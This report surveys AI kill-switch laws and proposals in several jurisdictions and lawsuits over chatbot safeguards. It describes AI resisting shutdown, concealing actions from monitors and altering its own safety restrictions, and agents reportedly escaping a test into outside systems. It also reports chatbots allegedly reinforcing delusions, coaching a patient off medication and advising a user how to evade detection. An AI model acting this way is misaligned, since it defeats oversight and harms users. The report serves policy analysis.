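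A law can make a company build a stop, make the company use it, or let an authority order it. Any one of these is weak without the others. If the law only made the furniture shop install a switch, the shop could leave it untouched while its chatbot did harm. If the law only made the shop stop in an emergency, the shop might find that it had no quick way to do so. An authority's order is equally useless if nobody has built the means to obey it. The seven laws combine these elements very unevenly:

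| Law | Must a company build a stop? | Must it use one? | Can an authority order one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, in high-risk systems | Yes, if a high-risk system may present a risk | Yes, by restricting, withdrawing or recalling a system or model |
| Korea, informatization law | No, the government may only recommend it | Only on request | Yes, to prevent imminent harm to people |
| Korea, AI law | No | No | Yes, after an investigation finds a violation |
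| Vietnam, AI law | No | Yes, after a serious incident | Yes |
| China, rules on generative AI | No | Yes, for illegal content | Yes, in serious cases or if the provider refuses to correct a violation |
| China, rules on human-like services | No | Yes, on discovering a major security threat | Yes, on the same conditions |
| California AI Transparency Act | No | Yes, by revoking the licence of a customer who disables the labelling of AI content | A court can, if public lawyers sue |

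### The EU's stop button

The EU AI Act's stop requirement applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or control the safety parts of machinery. The furniture shop's chatbot would not normally be one. Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The Act doesn't explain what a safe state is. An introductory passage adds that the system should have built-in limits it can't override, which would matter for agents that resist shutdown.

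Under Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act, deployers must suspend use of a high-risk system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities if they have "reason to consider" that it may endanger people's health, safety or rights even when used as instructed. This is a fairly low standard of evidence, which makes sense when waiting would do more harm than a needless stop.

The models behind most chatbots fall under separate rules for general-purpose AI. Article 93(1)(c) lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can also sign a voluntary Code of Practice. Measure 4.2 commits signatories to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable, but each company judges for itself whether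 the risks are unacceptable.

The EU delayed the rules on high-risk systems in a package of amendments called the Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The dates are now:

| Provision | Who acts | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(e), stop button | Provider | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
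| Article 26(5), suspension of use | Deployer | The same dates |
| Article 93(1)(c), withdrawal of a model | European Commission | 2 August 2026 |
| Code of Practice, Measure 4.2 | Companies that signed | August 2025, when the duties it supports took effect |

As of December 2026, the AI Act does not yet require anyone to build a stop button, and even when it does, no public authority will be able to press it. A national authority that finds a system breaking the rules can require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. That is three weeks, enough time for a system giving one harmful reply a second, as in the earlier example, to give 1.8 million. The authority can set a much shorter deadline, and the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system that customers already have. But this is a procedure for removing a defective product from sale,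 and it would be slow against a fault that does its damage in half an hour.

### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea has had a law on "emergency shutdown" since 2020. The head of any central government agency may ask a company to activate its shutdown function to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the government can only recommend that companies build the function, so a company could be required to activate one it doesn't have. Perez also doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because every agency holds it and no institution is responsible for using it.

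Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, hardly improves on this. A minister can order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation. The law mentions emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into how to do it.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibilities more completely than any other national law in the survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also require a suspension. Because these measures follow an incident, somebody may already have been harmed. For systems that were running before the law took effect, the authorities can act on a risk of serious harm alone, but only during a transition period of 12 months, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance.

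China's rules on human-like services took effect on 15 July 2026. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit functions or stop the service, and keep the records. If a violation harms life or health, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, roughly $30,000. This is trivial for a large company, so the threat of an order to stop the service is probably a stronger reason to comply. A provider must also notify users before it ends a service, and stop promptly when a user asks to leave.

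The UK has no comparable law. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the government has rejected calls for an AI kill switch. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that Britain's export controls could cover AI but are mainly meant to keep sensitive technology from leaving the country. They would do little about an American model running on American servers.

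### Crisis protocols in American states

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship with the user. An operator may not let such a chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a protocol to prevent it from producing suicide and self-harm content, including by referring users to a crisis service. This requirement doesn't oblige the operator to be able to stop a conversation that is going wrong.

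Twelve states have passed 13 laws of this general kind. All require the operator to disclose that the user is talking to a machine and to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Georgia, Connecticut and Washington also ban statements designed to discourage users from taking a break. According to Perez, none requires the operator to end the interaction. The laws also don't require the milder step of stopping the model's replies while keeping the user connected to help.

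Under California's SB 243, anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, damages of at least $1,000 per violation, and legal fees. A bereaved family there can therefore sue without waiting for a public official to act. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

A California bill called the PAUSE Act, which was not enacted, would have gone further. If a user made a second credible statement of crisis within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator reviewed it. The operator could not have described the pause as a punishment. This is close to the category 2 stop that seems best for such conversations, but it would have needed a lot of staff. If one in ten of the 1.35 million people in the earlier estimate for ChatGPT triggered a pause each week, and each review took ten minutes, OpenAI would need 750 moderators. With too few, a suicidal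 user could wait hours for the chatbot to reply again.

States have done less about the most capable models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls. Neither law lets an official stop a model. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" and to state in advance when they would do so. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

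The closest thing to a binding stop in American AI law is a labelling rule in California's AI Transparency Act. A developer that learns that a customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours, though the system keeps running for everyone else.

### What the voluntary standards ask for

The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more direct than most of these laws. Under item MANAGE 2.4, organisations should have mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use, and should assign responsibility for using them. The trigger doesn't depend on anyone having been hurt. But the framework is voluntary, and MANAGE 2.4 sets no time limit for a stop.

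ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is weaker because a company could follow it without being able to stop its system. An annex of guidance suggests considering a rollback plan and support for turning features off when planning for failures. It also suggests telling users how and when to override the system.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It would cover AI systems whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the technology to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The definition includes firms that run a product built on such a model,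 so it might apply to a large deployer that did not train a model itself. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions within 90 days and then every year.

A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it.

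Throttling is not among these required abilities. The bill only tells the department to consider it when writing the detailed rules, along with disabling a single capability and switching to a backup or an earlier version. But the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes throttling as something companies would have to be able to do, and Anadolu, a Turkish news agency, also presents the milder measures as firm duties. If the department left throttling out of its rules, companies would have to be able to stop a system but not to throttle it, even though throttling is less disruptive and could be justified on much weaker evidence.

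#### When the government could order a stop

The department could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. It would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. An incident qualifies if an AI system:

- sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- does something its developer or operator didn't intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
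- conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; or
- pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, for instance by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Only the trigger for deaths and damage requires anyone to suffer harm. The unintended-goal trigger is so loose that it could arguably cover an agent that gives away a games console against its operator's wishes. An order must be proportionate, so the department presumably couldn't shut down a model for that, but a company would still struggle to predict what would count.

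In other ways the triggers are too narrow. The incident must already have happened, so discovering a new way around a model's safeguards would not be enough, even though that was the government's reason for the Fable 5 directive. The bill also leaves unclear whether ten suicides after ten separate conversations would count as one incident.

Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count either. That exclusion could cover the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises this possibility because the breach began in an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A court could say that the test ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's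 production systems were not one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the test was still under way. A clearer rule would exclude only incidents that stay inside the test environment.

#### Obeying and appealing an order

A company that received an order would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm to the department that it had complied. Officials would check compliance by audit or inspection and report to Congress.

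The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. The department would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. At the $40 million a day assumed earlier, a mistaken order to shut down a model that hospitals and banks depend on could do $280 million in damage before the department had to answer. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for when the model may return. A short expiry date with the option to renew would force officials to look at the evidence again.

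Fines would be up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from its system takes in over $20 million a day, so the fine could be less than the revenue it would lose by obeying a shutdown order. The attorney general could still ask a court to intervene, which would probably worry such a company more than the fine.

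The bill does not make developers legally responsible for harm their software causes, although FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that it would. The bill also gives injured people no right to sue.

### Where the proposals stand

On 26 November 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, between the November elections and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, a member will have to reintroduce it.

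Its chances may be better next year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers and that Lieu is about to join the party's House leadership. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring counts mandatory kill switches among the ideas with growing support in both parties, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

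*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from a Georgetown University research centre, points to rival proposals in a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a House bill from Representative Tom Kean. In September, California's governor issued an executive order to advance the creation of a kill switch. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Oregon's governor ordered the state to develop safeguards for buying AI, which include considering a kill switch for some systems. A purchasing rule is modest, but a state can enforce it by choosing another supplier.

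### Should the government hold the switch?

Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, so companies need a way to stop it and the government needs clear authority to make them. In October, he and Brett Guthrie, a Republican, supported a kill switch but rejected a general slowdown of AI. Guthrie said China would not stop, so Congress should deal with the immediate threats. A kill switch fits that position because it doesn't prevent anyone from building a more capable model.

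Perez's incident data only partly support this case. The usual gap across all incidents was legal authority, but in those closest to the bill's triggers, which involved agents or physical harm, it was technology. The data therefore support the bill's duty to build a way to stop more strongly than the power to order a stop.

#### A false baseline

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objects in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that companies would build only what the government requires, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". He thinks they might compete to be safer without the rule.

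The Knight Capital case gives Thierer's argument some support, because Knight's staff had checked a list of existing controls and concluded that the firm complied with the rules. But Knight's losses don't show that it would have been safer with no rule. AI companies have had years to compete on this, and Perez found that none of the leading developers' frameworks commits them to halting a running model. The better response to Thierer is to require regular drills and a maximum time to stop, because a company can't meet those requirements with just a list of controls.

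Thierer also fears that American rules would put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. He compares AI with commercial drones, where he says years of approvals and paperwork let China take over the market. The comparison is a weak argument against requiring an off-switch, since a company doesn't need approval to release a model and the big developers already have most of the controls. It is a stronger argument against unpredictable government orders, since a foreign hospital may well avoid an American model that an official in Washington can switch off without notice.

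#### Abuse of the power

Thierer calls a government switch over any communications technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if officials abuse it, and cites the constitutional protection of free speech. Congress considered an "internet kill switch" in 2010 and dropped it, partly because of such fears. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, would leave the switch with the companies that own the models.

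The bill's supporters can reply that the company would still operate the switch, since officials would have no direct access to its servers. They can also point out that the government has already forced a shutdown without this law. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it. A law with named triggers, reports to Congress and court review would be a clear improvement on an unpublished directive.

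That reply has a gap, because nothing in the bill stops the government from using export controls again. Officials who couldn't show that a covered incident had occurred could use those controls, as they did in June, and would have fewer conditions to meet. To restrain them, the law would have to be the only way to order such a shutdown, or at least apply the same conditions to every other way.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that proposals for kill switches leave dangerously unclear who decides, what the switch turns off and when using it is justified. The Lieu bill settles who decides but is much vaguer about what is turned off and when. An order could require anything from suspending one account to shutting down the system, and the triggers for issuing one are loose.

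A law has to be somewhat vague about what to turn off, because the right target depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues write that blocking an internet address may be enough to stop a criminal using a commercial model, while stopping an escaped agent may require several firms to act together. Officials would have to find out where the incident comes from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to confirm that it worked. A law can't answer these questions in advance, but it could require officials to answer them in writing in every order.

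#### A new weakness

An opinion article in CyberScoop compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government scheme for encrypted telephones that gave officials a built-in way to listen. It argues that mandatory shutdown controls would create new weaknesses across digital infrastructure, and that Congress should instead require adversarial testing, stronger security and clear liability.

The comparison to the Clipper chip overstates the danger. The chip gave the government a way to decrypt private calls, whereas this bill would have a company keep controls over its own servers, which it needs anyway. The remaining risk is that an attacker could impersonate the department and trick a company into cutting off millions of users. Companies and officials would need a secure way to confirm that an order is genuine, which the bill doesn't provide.

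#### Whether an order would work

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has endorsed kill switches for agents, but Bill Gates, the company's co-founder, calls them "not enough" and wants continuous automated monitoring. Their views are compatible, since someone has to detect a problem before a switch can help. The bill deals mainly with the switch and the order, and requires no particular monitoring, even though concealment from a monitor is one of its triggers.

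An order to one company may also fail to stop an agent. In the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen explains that the program around a model can be as short as 20 or 30 lines and can switch to another company's model if the first goes offline. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That is true, but a stop can be useful without being guaranteed. The program still needs a computer to run on, an account with a model provider and credentials for whatever it is attacking. Hugging Face ended the intrusion on its own systems by cutting network access, without knowing whose agents were responsible.

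In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials have a quick, lawful way to cut the electricity to a rogue AI system. Officials would first have to find the right building. Even without grid power, the data centre might keep running on its own backup supply, as happened in two recent cases when the grid connection failed. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to do it.

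Perez proposes to fill part of this gap by requiring a working stop at each point where someone can halt an agent, and by giving authorities emergency powers over the infrastructure that runs it. No law in his survey covers the computing hardware. The Lieu bill might not either, since a data centre that only rents machines to a developer may not count as operating the AI system. SB 1047 was better on this point because it would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to carry out a shutdown.

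## What lawsuits say about missing safeguards

Few laws require a company to be able to stop a chatbot, but people can still sue after a chatbot contributes to harm. Since 2024, bereaved families, survivors of attacks and a stalking victim have sued OpenAI, Google and Character Technologies, maker of the companion app Character.AI. Many claim that the company could have ended a conversation, closed an account or warned somebody, but did not.

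The complaints in these lawsuits contain dates, alarm scores and accounts of internal disagreements that companies rarely publish. But a complaint is one side's story, and lawyers often write it before they have access to the company's records. The company usually responds by asking the judge to dismiss the case. In ruling on that request, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiff still has to prove those allegations. None of the cases below had produced a reported verdict by December 2026.

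The lawsuits allege four kinds of failure: the company had no way to detect the danger, its alarm didn't trigger any action, it acted but then reversed the action or failed to follow up, or it used its kill switch too late. Several cases involve more than one.

### The Character.AI ruling

The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after becoming, she says, addicted to Character.AI. She blamed the app's design, including a lack of adequate protection for children. That alleged lack of protection most closely resembles a missing detector.

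In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. The law firm Winston & Strawn explains that the judge treated the app as a product, so Garcia could sue over defects in its design, though not over the ideas or expressions within it. This distinction probably helps plaintiffs who complain about missing safeguards, because the lack of an alarm or of a way to end a chat looks like a matter of design rather than expression. The judge also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. She did not decide that the app needed any particular safeguard.

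The judge dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally caused emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google remained a defendant because of its alleged part in building the technology. It strongly disagreed, and said it had not created, designed or managed the Character.AI app.

Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury tested Garcia's evidence, and the settlement doesn't establish that either side was right.

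### Dangers that nobody detected

Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, sued OpenAI over the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. She claims that the chatbot either failed to "connect the dots" or was never designed to recognise the threat, according to the Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

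If no alarm went off, plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI should have built a better one, but OpenAI can reply that it knew nothing. Plaintiffs can more easily show what the company knew when an alarm did go off, which may be why the best-known complaints cite so many.

### Alarms with no action attached

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored each of Adam's messages and images in real time and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 with scores above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

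The family also claims that ChatGPT had stored Adam's age and recognised injuries in photographs he uploaded after earlier attempts. They say no system ever stopped a conversation with him, although OpenAI could stop conversations, direct users to help and send messages to human reviewers.

If the figures are right, even a rule that alerted a reviewer only when a message scored above 90% could have produced 23 alerts. Whether such a rule was workable depends on how many other users' messages scored that high, and only OpenAI has that number.

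Nobody acted on the detector's earlier alarms, and the detector itself also failed. It scored Adam's last photograph, which showed his preparations for suicide, at 0%. Software would have missed this most dangerous moment if it judged each upload separately, but could have caught it by also counting the earlier alarms.

It is unclear whether OpenAI recorded these scores at the time. The family's lawyers may have produced them after Adam's death by running his messages through OpenAI's free classifier for programmers. In that case, the scores would show only what OpenAI could have detected. OpenAI's internal records should resolve this.

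#### The comparison with copyright

The Raines' best-known argument is that OpenAI already used automatic refusals for less serious matters. Their lawyers give the example of a user who is refused the full text of a book because it is under copyright. ChatGPT also refused when Adam asked for a picture of a famous person. When the subject was suicide, however, its instructions were to "take extra care".

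The comparison with copyright refusals shows that OpenAI could make ChatGPT refuse a request, but it is weaker evidence that the same method would have protected Adam. Software can compare a reply with the text of a known book, but there is no list of every dangerous conversation about suicide, and many conversations that mention suicide are about grief, fiction or schoolwork. The copyright refusal Adam received blocked one reply and ended by inviting him to ask for something else, so the chat stayed open, although the family describes these refusals as stopping the conversation.

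A narrower and much stronger argument is that OpenAI could have blocked every reply that gave practical help with a suicide method while letting the rest of the conversation continue.

The family claims that OpenAI instead loosened its rules on self-harm. Early versions of ChatGPT refused to discuss the subject. In May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced that rule with an instruction to let users feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". The new rules still told ChatGPT not to encourage or enable self-harm. In February 2025, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content.

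Keeping a suicidal person talking can be a reasonable choice, but it makes the quality of each reply more important. The complaint cites test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5. GPT-4o successfully handled requests for self-harm instructions in 100% of single-question tests, but in only 73.5% of tests with several turns.

#### How OpenAI answers the Raines

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, the company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also blamed his misuse of the product, the Hindustan Times reports.

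The 100 referrals could help either side. They suggest that ChatGPT had a safeguard that activated often. But they also suggest that it detected a crisis more than 100 times. A hotline number is a sensible first response but a poor one to keep repeating, so OpenAI would have to explain why the response never became stronger.

#### Gavalas v. Google

Joel Gavalas sued Google in March 2026 after his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide. He alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, drew Jonathan into delusions and violent plans, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*. Jonathan allegedly once went to a place near an airport to intercept a truck that never came.

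The family's central allegation about safeguards, quoted in Fortune (2026), is that Google's software never detected a risk of self-harm, "no escalation controls were activated, and no human ever intervened". Google replies that Gemini told Jonathan it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Google also told CBS News that it consults medical professionals when designing protections for users in distress.

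IBTimes UK reports that the complaint also alleges Google's moderation system put 38 "sensitive query" markers on the account between August and early October 2025, although the previous allegation alone suggests Google had no working detector. These markers cover violence and illegal activity as well as self-harm, so all 38 could have concerned something other than suicide. If the report is accurate, the case fits the pattern of a system that flags content without triggering any action, because Google allegedly neither restricted the account nor had anyone read the conversations.

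Google's reply doesn't fully answer this point. A model can recommend a hotline without alerting anyone at the company, so both accounts could be true. Google needs to show whether the markers were supposed to prompt any action.

The resemblance to the Raine case is not strong evidence that such failures are common, because the same law firm represents both families and naturally looks for similar facts.

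#### A death after the new safeguards

OpenAI can answer many of these suits by pointing to changes it has made since, but that may be harder with the suit brought by the parents of Mathias Habib. Mathias, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, months after OpenAI began sending alerts to parents who had linked their accounts to their children's. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports the family's claim that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died. The family says OpenAI was able to flag dangerous conversations or restrict users, but alerted neither the family nor the authorities.

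The parents filed their suit in October 2026. If they had linked their accounts, the alert failed. If they hadn't, the parties will dispute whether OpenAI should have relied on a safeguard that families have to turn on.

### A ban that lasted one day

In April 2026, a woman suing as Jane Doe accused OpenAI of restoring the account of a man who was stalking her. Most of the dates below come from Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports the date OpenAI gave for the final suspension.

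| Date | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | OpenAI closes the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and rejects his appeal the same day |
| 29 August | OpenAI restores the account and apologises for closing it by mistake |
| 31 August | He has sent OpenAI a link to a report about Doe, and staff treat his emails as a login problem |
| 13 November | Doe tells OpenAI that he is using ChatGPT to stalk her, and asks for a permanent ban |
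| 14 November | OpenAI calls her report "extremely serious and troubling", then never contacts her again |
| January 2026 | Police arrest him, and he faces four felony counts covering bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon |
| 8 April | A court orders his release on procedural grounds, and OpenAI suspends the account |
| 9 April | Doe sues |

Doe says ChatGPT told the man that he was sane and had been wronged. She says it also wrote dozens of mock psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. One of her claims is negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it.

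The account of the ban is fairly well supported because the man copied Doe on his emails with OpenAI, and her lawyers quote them. But she had not seen his chats when she sued, and the emails don't fully support some of the complaint's other claims. The complaint begins by alleging that a member of OpenAI's safety team restored an account containing a conversation called "Violence list expansion". Her evidence for that title is a screenshot from 25 September, four weeks after OpenAI restored the account. The email restoring the account, as her lawyers quote it, doesn't mention a human reviewer.

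OpenAI may also have had a good reason to lift the ban. The man was writing obsessively about breathing, suffocation and disease, and a weapons classifier could have mistaken this for writing about weapons. Doe's lawyers argue that his later arrest proves the ban was right. The arrest shows that he may have been dangerous, but not that the flagged messages were about weapons.

Her complaint of 13 November is the strongest part of the case. By then, OpenAI had the victim's name, a description of the abuse and an earlier alarm on the same account. A reviewer who looked at all three together would have had good grounds for at least a temporary suspension, whatever the first alarm had meant.

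OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. Its claim to have first heard then is hard to reconcile with its reply to Doe in November, 145 days earlier, unless "the situation" means only the man's release. Doe alleged on 9 April that OpenAI still hadn't suspended the account, which is wrong if OpenAI's date is right.

The following week, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April. Her lawyer, Jay Edelson, said the judge had done in less than one business day what OpenAI had refused to do for months. That is a little unfair, since OpenAI said it had already blocked the account. The order still mattered because it stopped OpenAI from lifting the ban a second time.

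### A ban without a call to the police

The largest group of suits concerns the attack at Tumbler Ridge in Canada on 10 February 2026, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's first account in June 2025 without telling the police.

By November 2026, survivors, victims' families, the government of British Columbia and the local school district had 41 suits against OpenAI in federal court in California, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). Unlike in the Raine case, the two sides agree on the main events and argue about whether OpenAI should have called the police.

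#### Who decided not to call

The plaintiffs say some of OpenAI's own staff wanted to call. Their accounts differ in the details:

- A suit filed in British Columbia in March says about 12 employees saw an imminent risk and recommended calling the police, but that company leaders "rebuffed" them, according to Barrie 360.
- Later complaints say OpenAI's investigations team found a credible threat and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled it. This comes from OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).
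- Infobae reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees who reviewed the account wanted to contact the authorities.

These accounts could all describe one event, since a dozen people may have joined a discussion that began with two reviewers. OpenAI says it concluded the case didn't meet its threshold for a referral. If the plaintiffs can prove that a public relations team made the decision, their claim will be much stronger than if safety staff disagreed about a hard judgment.

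#### The second account

OpenAI didn't find the attacker's second account until after the shooting, so its ban failed to cut off the attacker's access, even if the company was right not to call the police.

ChatGPT may have made the attacker harder to detect. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* repeats a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT advised the attacker to avoid alarms by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. If the logs confirm this, the plaintiffs can argue that the model helped the attacker evade OpenAI's own detector.

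Some of the suits also challenge the model's design. The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived with severe injuries, claims that OpenAI built GPT-4o to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate" violent thoughts when the model should have interrupted them, according to Michigan Public (2026). On this view, several safeguards failed, of which the police were the last.

#### OpenAI's defence

Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports that the company filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September. Infobae summarises the arguments in its latest filing, from November:

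- The First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot.
- OpenAI had no duty to tell the police. California law makes psychotherapists protect people whom a patient threatens, but neither OpenAI nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.
- ChatGPT is a changing online service and not a product, so product liability law doesn't apply.
- None of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and use of ChatGPT fell from about 30 messages a day to about three from November 2025.

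The last argument is about whether anyone could have foreseen this attack. The missing reference to the school helps OpenAI, because police who received a warning in June 2025 might not have known whom to protect. The fall in messages is less persuasive. A person close to acting may have less need to talk about it, and a user who has learned to avoid triggering alarms will give fewer signs of danger.

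Sam Altman's apology for not alerting the police doesn't settle whether OpenAI had a legal duty to alert them, because a company can regret a decision even if it had no legal duty to act differently.

### Switches used too late

A late stop is the hardest pattern to isolate, because nearly every plaintiff could say the company should have acted sooner. The clearest example of a late stop is the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, although her family's reported case is mainly about a missing rule.

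The parents of an epilepsy patient sued OpenAI in October 2026. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan, which no doctor had approved, for her to stop taking her seizure medicine over about 25 days, and urged her to hide it from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that she died on 12 February 2026, and that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app the next day.

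The one-day gap is misleading because Wan took her last dose on about 10 February, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw the model by about mid-January to prevent the plan from starting. The family could cite the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 as an early warning, although OpenAI rolled that update back. OpenAI later retired the whole model, but that doesn't prove it considered the model dangerous.

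The family's main argument is a version of the Raines' comparison. Under OpenAI's published rules, no user can override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, while the guidance on regulated medical advice has lower authority. The parents say medication deserved the same fixed limit. But a total ban on medication advice would also block harmless questions, such as whether to take a pill with food. A ban on helping users plan to stop a prescribed medicine without a doctor would be easier to defend.

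OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said Wan had used a model it has since discontinued. It had not answered in court when the suit was reported.

Parts of other cases also fit this pattern. OpenAI told Canadian police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker only after the shooting, according to Global News. In the stalking case, it permanently suspended the account more than seven months after its software first issued an alert.

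### What the courts have decided

No reported ruling has found that a company was liable for lacking a stop or failing to use one. The cases stood as follows in December 2026:

| Case | Main pattern alleged | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia | No adequate detector | Mostly survived a motion to dismiss, then settled in January 2026 |
| Florida State shooting | No adequate detector | OpenAI moved to dismiss in September 2026, with no reported ruling |
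| Raine | Alarms with no action | Part of a coordinated group in California, with no reported ruling on liability |
| Gavalas | Alarms with no action | No reported ruling |
| Habib | Alarms with no action | Filed in October 2026 |
| Stalking (Doe) | Ban reversed, report not followed up | Temporary order in April 2026, with liability undecided |
| Tumbler Ridge | Ban not followed up | Motions to dismiss pending, with a hearing on other motions set for 17 December |
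| Wan | Missing rule, with a late withdrawal | Filed in October 2026 |

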